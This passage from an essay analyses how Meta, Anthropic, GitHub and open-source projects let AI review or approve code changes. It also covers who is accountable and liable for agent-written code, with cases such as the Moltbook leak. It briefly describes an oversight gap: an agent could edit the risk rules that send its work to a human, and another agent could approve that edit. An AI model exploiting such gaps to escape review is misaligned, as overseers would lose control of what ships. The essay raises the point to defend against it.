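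| A person | Job, experience, membership of a team that handles emergencies | Safest 5% | Yes |

The table shows the usual limits, but parts of the company can set their own. One organisation practically ignores the risk score for automated changes and relies on the AI review.

Meta, like Google, has people check a program only once if it always makes the same edit. RACER can write something different each time, so Meta judges a set of stored instructions by its past results. Over 60 days, changes made with those instructions must have caused no production incidents (failures serious enough for Meta to record and investigate), and few can have needed undoing or been rejected by people. Meta also requires a minimum number of merged changes, because ten changes without an incident are weak evidence. Even after 300 such changes, the true incident rate could still be as high as 1%, by the rule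 of three.

The next step removes changes that always need a person, whatever their score. These include changes to open-source code, changes to code covered by the American law on financial reporting, and any change a reviewer has already rejected. For changes by people, RADAR also excludes certain configuration files.

A machine-learning model at Meta gives every change a risk score, which estimates how likely the change is to cause harm, especially a production incident. Adams and colleagues give an example in which flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents.

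Then an AI reviewer reads the code itself. It looks for signs of safety, such as the removal of dead code, better logging, or reorganisation that leaves behaviour unchanged. It also looks for signs of risk, such as a mistake in logic, a security hole or a large structural change. If it finds even one sign of risk, it sends the change to a person. To approve a change, the AI reviewer must classify every part of it as safe and give a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. The automatic builds and tests must also be in an acceptable state.

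The next step again depends on the author. An automated change enters the codebase after a set time unless a person rejects it first. A human author can merge at once, and a colleague reviews the change afterwards. If the change passes a stricter set of checks, RADAR cancels that review. Authors can also wait for a colleague's opinion before merging.

A person may submit code that an agent wrote, and Adams and colleagues concede that this blurs their categories. The same agent-written edit could therefore face different rules depending on who submits it.

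### Safe changes and safe reviews

By the time Adams and colleagues wrote their paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. Most of that gap could exist simply because RADAR gets the easy changes and leaves the harder ones for people, so these rates are not good evidence that machines review code far better than people do.

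Sorting changes by risk score can produce groups with very different incident rates, even when nobody reviews the groups differently. At the example setting, if 10,000 changes cause 100 incidents, the 1,000 riskiest cause 60 of them, a rate of 6%. The other 9,000 cause 40, a rate of 0.44%, which is less than one-thirteenth as high.

RADAR takes its changes from the safest end of that second group. If the safest half of all changes caused 2 of the 100 incidents and the other half caused 98, the safest half would have 1/49 of the other half's incident rate. That is close to the 1/50 Meta reports, and again reviewing would have played no part in the difference. Meta doesn't publish how many incidents the safest half causes. But the score is mainly meant to predict incidents, so selecting changes by it should lower the incident rate more than the rollback rate, which is consistent with the reported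 gaps.

The rates also cover every change that RADAR reviewed, including about 200,000 that it did not merge itself. Some of those presumably went to a human reviewer. Others may never have entered the codebase, in which case they could not have caused an incident.

Adams and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't establish cause, since Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random. They mention in a footnote that experts examined the incidents by hand. The wording is unclear, but the experts seem to have concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This is better evidence for RADAR than the one-fiftieth figure, though the experts were judging after the fact. Meta could get a firmer answer by also sending a random tenth of eligible changes to human reviewers and counting the serious defects they find.

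Meta also relaxed the limit on the risk score, from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Afterwards RADAR approved about 60% of eligible changes, and Adams and colleagues saw no loss of safety. They don't give the earlier approval rate or separate incident rates for the two periods, so outsiders can't check how close the new limit is to one that would cause trouble.

The same problem affects a similar claim about Intercom, which makes customer service software. The design company ZURB reports in a newsletter that changes approved by AI at Intercom ship five times faster than changes approved by people and are reverted less often. ZURB gives this as an example of using a risk score to decide who reviews a change, so Intercom's AI presumably gets the easier changes too.

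Still, the results suggest that a company with good automatic tests, gradual releases and several years of incident records can identify a large group of changes that rarely cause incidents, and stop asking people to read them. Review also spreads knowledge of the codebase. Adams and colleagues think Meta is losing little of this benefit so far, because the changes RADAR handles are unlike the ones people usually review, but they expect the loss to grow if RADAR takes on more.

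### Anthropic's shrinking list

ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’* reported that when Anthropic launched its review tool in March 2026, it told customers that approving a change was "still a human call". But Cat Wu told Willison that by July the Claude Code team let AI alone review changes to the "outer layers" of its own product, while the owners of the most critical parts still read every change to them.

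The team took more than six months to reach that point. At first, people reviewed every change. When the AI reviewer seemed to catch every problem in certain files, the team stopped requiring human review for those files. After an incident, the team adds the change that caused it to a set of test cases and checks new versions of the AI reviewer against them.

This is a sensible way to build trust, but "every problem" can only mean every problem that someone noticed.

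In October, Wang (2026), writing with Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, described the team's rules in more detail in *How the Claude Code team does code review*. Wang argues that asking whether a person has read the code is an imprecise substitute for asking what could go wrong and which check would catch it. The team wants most changes to involve at most one person, who may be the author. It tracks how many people approve each change and how long changes wait for them. If rollbacks or incidents become more frequent, the team concludes that it has only moved the work from reviewing to repairing.

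Before anyone else looks at a change, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reviews the code in a fresh session. Once someone submits the change, further agents look for bugs and security holes, and any finding blocks the merge until someone fixes it or explains why it doesn't matter. A model then reads the change and puts it in one of three classes. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, a Japanese summary of the account, lists them:

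| Risk | Examples | People who must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, features for staff only, additions behind a switch that can turn them off | None |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as the automatic updater or the instructions that Claude Code gives the model | One |
| High | The riskiest code and a few special cases | Two |

A second model can still flag a low-risk change for another person's opinion. After a change is merged, employees use the new version before customers do.

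From June to September, the number of merged changes more than doubled and the share that the team had to undo fell by more than 40%. These are good results for a period of such growth, but the total number of undone changes may still have risen. If merged changes had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by 40%, the team would have undone 20% more changes than before (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). The measure may also miss some failures. When a new feature causes problems, the team can turn off its switch, which may not count as undoing the change. Teams also rarely undo code that works but is hard to maintain.

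In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a programmer who blogs as paddo (2026) considers the process good but objects that Claude is its only AI reviewer. In paddo's own logs, a different company's model or another second model found a serious bug in 29 of 51 changes that Claude had already passed. These are one person's records and judgments of what counts as serious, and they don't include a comparison with a second review by Claude, which might have found some of the same bugs. Still, the result is what one would expect if a model overlooks its own kind of mistake.

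The Claude Code team also holds that nobody needs a complete mental model of its codebase, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). Naur would have called such a program dead or dying. The team could reply that someone still knows each part, at least in the critical areas where owners read the changes, but this reply is weaker for the outer layers.

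Customers can now copy the arrangement. In November Anthropic began selling Claude Approvals, which approves changes according to a policy that the customer's team writes (Help Net Security, *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review*, 2026). It is separate from the review tool, which still only comments. Anthropic recommends that most customers first run it without letting its approvals take effect, so that they can compare its decisions with their own.

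A company has to protect the rules that decide which changes a person must read. *We don't require human review on most PRs anymore* describes a company that lets Claude approve low-risk changes but treats its risk rules as high-risk code, so a person must approve any edit to them. Otherwise an agent could change the rule that sends its work to a human reviewer, and another agent could approve the edit.

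### Giving up human reading

Kun Chen, a former senior engineer at Meta who now works alone, has largely stopped reviewing code, according to Osmani. He runs 20 to 30 agents at a time and releases about 40 changes a day. He puts his effort into detailed plans, which the agents follow for hours, and steps in when an agent gets stuck. An automatic check he built examines the code before it enters the product.

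So a person has thought about what each change is for, even if nobody reads the agent's code. The plan records the reason for the change, which is one of the things reviewers complain is missing from AI-written changes, but not what the agent assumed where the plan gave no instructions. Chen is also the only person who has to understand his product, so he loses less by not reading the code than a team would. Osmani considers the approach rational for Chen but risky for a company with an old codebase and many users.

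Thorsten Ball, who also builds coding agents, predicted in September that "code review will die". Osmani (2026) replies in *The Code Nobody Reads* that line-by-line reading will end for a lot of code, but someone will still have to decide what to release and answer for it. He wrote that at Anthropic a person still approved what merged and chose how deeply to read it. The rules he helped describe a few weeks later require no approval for low-risk changes. The two accounts are consistent if the person who approves a change can be the one who gave the agent its task.

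### The cost of checking and the cost of undoing

Osmani, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, writes that he isn't neutral. He argues that programmers have long trusted the output of older code generators without reading it because someone could certify the generator once. Nobody can certify a language model that way because it doesn't reliably give the same answer twice, so trust has to come from checks on each piece of its work.

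Osmani thinks the speed at which an industry stops reading code depends on what it costs to check unread work and to undo failures that the checks miss. He expects every industry to stop reading most of its code eventually and disagrees with others mainly about the pace.

The argument is useful because it explains why Meta and Anthropic can go faster than a bank. One weakness is that the cost of undoing a failure includes the time before anyone notices it. The bug that made Claude Code forgetful was easy to remove, but engineers took more than a week to find it. Someone also has to estimate both costs before reading the change. Osmani suggested in June that a configuration change deserves only an automatic check and a glance, whereas RADAR requires human review of a person's changes to certain configuration files.

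An agent at an online shop writes 900 lines of code to redesign the page where customers read product reviews. The change is easy to check, since anyone can open the page and compare it with the design. It is also easy to undo, because the shop can bring back the old page by flipping a switch. Under the Claude Code team's rules, the change would probably need no human approval.

The other change is ten lines that make the shop retry a payment if the payment service doesn't answer within five seconds. The tests all pass because they use a stand-in for the payment service that answers immediately. But sometimes the real service has taken the money and is only slow to reply, and then the customer pays twice. A test that catches this needs a stand-in that takes the money and doesn't reply, and someone has to think of building it. Rolling back the code takes minutes but doesn't refund the customers.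 With 3,000 orders a day and a slow reply on 1% of them, 30 customers a day would pay twice until somebody complained.

A company that weighs the two costs would have its reviewer read the ten lines, whereas one that chose by size would have them read the 900. Careful reading also works better on the ten lines, because people find a larger share of the defects in a small change.

A staged release would limit the damage, but the shop may take weeks to notice a pattern. If 1% of customers get the new version, there will be only about one double payment every three days.

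The shop can do more by making double charges impossible. Many payment services let a shop attach a unique number to each order, and they ignore a second charge with the same number. The important check is then a single test that sends the same charge twice and confirms that the customer pays once. The change might still deserve a reader, but going without one is much less risky. Companies that want people to read less code could put more effort into preventing failures this way.

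Neither cost reveals much about maintainability on the day of release. The 900 lines could contain another duplicate like `format_price`, and an AI reviewer that leaves out tidying, as the Claude Code team's does, wouldn't report it. Removing the duplicate is easy that afternoon but much harder two years later, when other code depends on both copies. In his June essay, Osmani allows for this by also asking how long the code will live and how many people need to understand it.

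A company that expects to keep its code for years could regularly review a sample of the changes that no person read. The company that protects its risk rules does something close to this. It labels every change that only an AI approved and reviews those changes in a weekly meeting.

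## Who answers for code that a model wrote?

Suppose the online shop's agent makes the checkout retry slow payments, no person reads the change, and 30 customers a day are charged twice. Somebody has to explain how this happened, somebody has to repair the code and probably maintain it afterwards, and somebody has to refund the customers and pay for any other harm. People call each of these duties accountability, but one person can have one without the others.

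If a programmer had written the change by hand, her colleagues would probably expect her to explain and fix it. She could say, for example, that she had assumed the payment service always responds within five seconds. The shop would pay the refunds, since the customers bought from the shop.

If an agent wrote the change, the shop still owes the refunds. It can also still put someone in charge of the repair, though that person may first have to learn how the code works. The explanation is the easiest to lose, since the person who prompted the agent may not know it and a new session of the agent can only reconstruct it. The agent can help with the repair and the explanation, but it has no money, job or reputation to lose.

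In *AI Can Code (But It Doesn’t Care About Quality)*, a technical lead at the forum software company Discourse worries about the same loss of knowledge. When a piece of code breaks now, one or two people usually know it. If AI did all the writing and reviewing, everyone would have to start from zero. The lead wants reviewers to ask contributors whether they understand their code, and never to accept "AI wrote it" as an excuse.

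### Shared responsibility

People who expect to answer for their code may also take more care with it beforehand. For *Accountability in Code Review* (2025), Alami, Jensen and Ernst interviewed 16 software engineers about why they felt accountable for the quality of their code. The engineers mentioned their own standards, professional integrity, pride in good code and their reputation. In February 2024, the researchers also ran four online focus groups with 23 freelance programmers. Participants spent the first hour reviewing short pieces of Python code while playing roles such as junior developer, and the second hour discussing ChatGPT's reviews of code that 18 of them had written.

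People who had described their code as their own responsibility began to say "we" once colleagues were reviewing it, and reviewers felt responsible too. One reviewer said that after approving a change, "I'm also on the line at that point, not just the author".

ChatGPT's reviews did not have this effect. Participants thought many of its comments were good, but they could not hold a model accountable or win its respect. One said that if a model reviewed her code, she would be the only person responsible for it. Participants also distrusted the model, partly because it had not seen the rest of the code. Today's AI reviewers can search a whole codebase, so some of that distrust may have gone, but they still have nothing at stake.

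The participants were paid freelancers acting out a review for an hour, so the sense of shared responsibility may be stronger or weaker in a real team. The study also doesn't show that people who share responsibility find more defects. They might find fewer if the author and reviewer each rely on the other to catch mistakes. A follow-up, *Engagement in Code Review* (Alami, 2025), again found that engineers whose code a model reviewed felt accountable to their own professional standards but no longer to their peers.

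In both studies the model was the reviewer. When a model is the author, the person who approves the change shares responsibility with nobody, unless the prompter has read the code and is willing to defend it. If one model writes a change and another approves it, as Meta and Anthropic allow for low-risk changes, the only people who might feel accountable are those who wrote the approval rules.

### Who does the extra work

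Reviewers seem to notice the missing author mainly through the extra work it creates. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, which reports further answers from the survey of 239 practitioners in which most trusted AI-written changes less, calls this work reviewability debt. A change may look finished although nobody has explained its purpose, tested the risky parts or agreed to maintain it, so the reviewer has to sort this out. One respondent felt treated as "a human debugger" who cleans up after someone else's bot. Another complained of submissions that save the author ten minutes but take the reviewer an hour.

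The lack of a human author matters most when the reviewer would otherwise take the author's word for something. Programmers often submit changes that they say reorganise code without changing its behaviour. Tests can't fully confirm that the behaviour is unchanged. If the tests passed, 52% of respondents would probably accept such a change from a person without further explanation, but only 20% would do so for an AI-written one. The researchers treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of AI authorship alone, partly because the question about AI again came second.

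Before reading an AI-written change, 42% of respondents look for evidence that someone they know of will maintain the code, and 32% look for an explicit statement of ownership. Some would send changes that affect permissions or passwords to the owner of that part of the code.

Of 128 people who gave usable answers about how an author's effort affects their reviews, 57% said they put in more time or teaching when the author had visibly worked on the change. When a change seemed to come straight from a prompt, 45% described a review closer to an audit. Another 17% thought that only correctness, quality and ownership should matter. If the majority act as they say, beginners who rely on agents will get less teaching from reviewers, and so learn more slowly how to answer for their code.

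### Rules in open-source projects

A company can order an employee to repair a change, but open-source maintainers can't require an outside contributor to do the same. Some projects have therefore written rules that make a person responsible for every AI-written change.

Contributors to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, end each patch (a proposed change) with a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to contribute the code under the project's licence. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding this line, because only people can legally certify this. It also requires the person who submits the patch to review all the AI-written code and take full responsibility for it. This requirement goes well beyond the certificate, which covers where code came from and not whether it works.

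The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* require contributors to understand and be able to defend everything they submit. Maintainers may reject, without detailed review, patches from anyone who can't. If one prompt or a few produced most of the code, contributors should include the prompts, which would at least show the reviewer what the agent was asked to do.

According to *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (It's FOSS, 2026), the kernel's rules on AI code grew out of a 2025 meeting of maintainers, where the developer Sasha Levin promised to write down what they had agreed but did not commit to enforcing it. Enforcement would be difficult because a maintainer can't see whether a contributor has read the code. The best test is probably to ask the contributor questions about the code, but the contributor can have a model answer them.

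Linux kernel contributors must also mark patches that AI helped with. The mark originally named the model and its version. Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants*, changed it to say only that a language model was used, because model names advertised proprietary software for free and gave maintainers little information. The newer kernel text also requires AI assistants that look for bugs to try to reproduce a bug before reporting it and to state plainly what they could not build or test, because maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports.

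The compiler project LLVM is stricter about reading. Its policy lets contributors submit code that a model wrote, but they must read and review all of it before they ask anyone else to. The contributor is always the author, is fully accountable and must be able to answer questions. The policy also bans agents that act without human approval, with one exception so far, a bot that maintains some of the files used to build the software. People may not use AI on the easy problems that the project sets aside for newcomers to learn from.

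LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* cites a growing number of nuisance contributions during 2025 as the reason for the policy. It calls a contribution "extractive" if reviewing it takes maintainers more effort than the change is worth, so even a correct change can be unwelcome.

These two projects are fairly typical of those that have rules. For *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026) collected 281 policies, 245 of them from the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub and the rest from other well-known projects and organisations.

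| What the policy does | Share of 281 policies |
|---|---|
| Permits or encourages AI-written code | 83.3% |
| Forbids AI-written code | 14.9% |
| Requires a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing, testing or explaining | 67.3% |
| Requires contributors to disclose their use of AI | 48.8% |
| Makes the contributor accountable | 43.4% |
| Forbids AI in discussions with maintainers | 27.8% |

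No policy releases contributors from accountability, but more than half don't mention it. A few ask for little, such as that of Gemini Voyager, a browser extension, which doesn't require contributors to understand every line their agent wrote. Contributors to Requests, a widely used Python library, must delete any credit to a model as co-author and take "full ownership of every line". This policy makes responsibility clear, but deleting the credit hides the model's involvement from the reviewer.

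Hora and colleagues also counted ten kinds of countermeasure against low-quality AI submissions, 188 in total. Nearly half involved closing the change with little or no review, and a fifth involved banning the user. All ten kinds govern what a project accepts, and none requires contributors to repair a change that fails after the merge. So in practice, these policies mostly require contributors to explain a change before it is merged, and maintainers have to repair any failures afterward unless the contributor chooses to stay involved.

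Robles and German (2026), in *You can contribute if you*, examined why 209 projects had made such rules. The projects wanted to protect maintainers' limited time, keep someone accountable, have real conversations in review, avoid legal and quality problems, and leave newcomers a way to learn. Robles and German note that submitting a change used to be evidence of effort, because most people who were not serious gave up before finishing one. They took 118 of the policies they studied from an earlier, smaller study by Hora and Robbes, so the two surveys are not independent. They looked for a wide range of reasons and did not try to measure how common each one is.

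### Approval by a second person

Many organisations require approval from someone other than the author, so they have to decide who the author is when an agent wrote the code. The shop's programmer can't approve her own change. If she asks GitHub's agent, Copilot, to write it, GitHub still doesn't treat her as an independent reviewer. Under GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, her approval doesn't count toward the required number, and someone else must approve. Since June, projects' release notes have also credited the person who asked Copilot for a change (GitHub's *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests*, 2026).

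But the other approval no longer has to come from a person. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes an option, off by default, that lets administrators count Copilot's approval toward the required number. They can limit it to certain files. GitHub (2026) announced in August that Copilot can also review changes by its own agent. Neither announcement rules out counting Copilot's approval on those changes. If a project did count it, Copilot could approve a change that its own agent wrote, even though the programmer who asked for the change could not.

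Companies that handle card payments must follow PCI DSS, a security standard set by the card industry. According to the section reproduced in WithPCI's *6.2.3.1 If manual code reviews are performed for bespoke and custom software*, if people review a company's own code before release, the reviewers must not be "the originating code author". They must know how to review code and write it securely, and management must approve the result. This condition covers only manual reviews, though, and WithPCI's copy of the parent requirement allows automated reviews instead. If its assessor accepted an AI reviewer as an automated process, the shop could release the payment change without a second person reading it. Stanford University IT's *Custom Application Code Change Reviews Policy*, which seems to follow an older version of the standard, requires a reviewer other than the author and doesn't limit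 this to manual reviews.

"Originating code author" could literally mean the agent, which would defeat the purpose of the rule by letting the prompter do the manual review. A prompter who believes the €50 limit applies before discount codes will see nothing wrong with code that applies it that way. GitHub's rule is better because it treats the person who had the idea as the author. Another problem is that the standard is about security holes, so a reviewer could follow it fully and still miss the double payments.

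### Liability

Neither project rules nor the card standard settles who compensates people harmed by faulty software. In the European Union, the Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, whether the software runs on the customer's device or over the internet.

Under the directive, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A manufacturer therefore can't escape liability by showing that a model wrote the code or that a competent engineer reviewed it. It may have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but not merely because its own reviewers missed it.

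If an app that controls a heater starts a fire, the directive covers injuries and damage to private property. It also covers the destruction of private data, such as a customer's family photos. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or breaches of privacy on their own, so the shop's customers who paid twice would have to rely on contract and consumer law.

A company that can't explain its code is in a weak position in court. Judges can order it to disclose evidence and must presume that the product was defective if it doesn't. If a case is so technical that the injured person would have excessive difficulty proving the defect or its link to the damage, they may need to show only that it is likely. The company then has to disprove it, which is harder if nobody there has ever understood the code.

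The directive makes businesses liable, not the employee who approved a change. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, which protects many volunteers. But a manufacturer that builds such software into a product is liable for its defects, even though the manufacturer's staff have probably never read most of the code.

It is less clear whether the company behind a coding agent could share the liability. The maker of a defective component can be liable along with the manufacturer, but the directive's preamble says that source code as such is not a product. This suggests that OpenAI would not be liable merely because Codex wrote the faulty lines, though no court has yet had to decide the question.

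### Blame without control

A company can satisfy many of these rules by having a person put their name to each change. People disagree about whether this achieves anything. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash, the person in Elish's cases protects the system and the organisation that built it by absorbing the blame.

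One of those cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think it was closed. The light showed only that the control system had signaled the valve to close. Much of the blame nevertheless fell on the operators.

A reviewer who sees only that the tests passed can take the blame for code without having checked it. Suppose a company expects an engineer to approve 30 agent-written changes a day, each several hundred lines long. At the 125 lines an hour that Fagan recommended, reading even one would take hours. Colleagues will see the engineer as an obstacle if they refuse to approve the changes, but if an approved change fails, the engineer will be on record as having approved it.

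This objection has less force against the kernel's rule. People who submit model-written patches to Linux chose to use a model, can take as long as they like to read the code, and can decide not to submit it. The reviewer with 30 changes a day has no such control over what they sign for.

Defenders of signing for unread code reply that people have always answered for work they didn't inspect. Programmers don't read the machine instructions that a compiler produces from their code. They also use libraries of other people's code without reading them. Managers are responsible for the work of employees they can't watch all day.

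The comparison with compilers is good for tasks where an exact check exists. Programmers trust a compiler because the language has a definition, many thousands of people use the same compiler, and a bug that one of them finds can be fixed for everyone. A programmer can also explain her program without reading the compiler's output, because the code she wrote determines what the program does. But a prompt such as "retry slow payments" leaves open what happens if the service has already taken the money, so the agent has to decide. The comparison is much closer when an agent rewrites a working program, since the company can check the new version against the old.

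Libraries are a better precedent for liability than for repair. European law will make manufacturers liable for open-source components they never read. But a popular library has maintainers who know it and many users who report its faults. The shop is the only user of the code its agent wrote, so nobody else will find the double payments or send a fix.

Employees are the closest comparison, because they too get vague instructions and have to use their judgement. The law in many countries makes an employer pay for harm that employees cause in their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. But a manager has reasons to trust an employee's work without seeing it, because she can usually remember why she did something, may be embarrassed by a mistake and may lose her job over it. A manager can stop giving work to an agent that keeps failing, much as Meta does when the changes made with a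 set of stored instructions cause incidents. This protects the company from the agent's next mistake, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to be careful.

In all three comparisons, the person who answers for the result also has some control over the risk. A programmer can choose another compiler or library, and a manager can choose whom to hire and how closely to check their work. So a person can reasonably answer for code they haven't read if they decided how the company would check it and can slow the work down or add checks when the existing ones fail. At a large company, that person is more likely to be the manager who set the approval rules than the engineer who approved the change. The manager should sign for the rules, and engineers should sign only for changes they had time to understand.

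### Moltbook

At a small company, one person can have all this control and still not know what to check. In January 2026, Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and humans mostly watch. He said publicly that he had written none of its code and that AI had built it from his idea.

Within days, the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and alter the site's database. It contained about 1.5 million access tokens, which an outsider could have used to take over the agents' accounts. It also contained about 35,000 email addresses and some private messages. Moltbook's web pages included a key to the database, which is normal for the service it used as long as the owner also sets rules about which data each visitor may see. Moltbook lacked those rules.

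Reading the code might not have revealed the problem, because no line was wrong and the reader would have had to know that something was missing. But even without reading any code, Schlicht could have had the site checked before opening it to the public. Automatic scanners look for databases without access rules, and a security specialist could have tested the site in an afternoon.

Schlicht was not a moral crumple zone, because he had chosen the tools, the checks and the launch date, and no employer was hurrying him. The repair did not depend on his knowing the code, since Moltbook, which Meta went on to buy in March, fixed the flaw within hours with help from Wiz. The exposure first harmed the users, who could not tell that the site's owner had not written its code or how he had checked it. The Product Liability Directive would not have helped them even if it had already applied, because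 it does not count a leak of private data by itself as damage. European users would have had to turn to data protection law, which makes whoever decides how personal data are used responsible for keeping them secure, regardless of who or what wrote the code.
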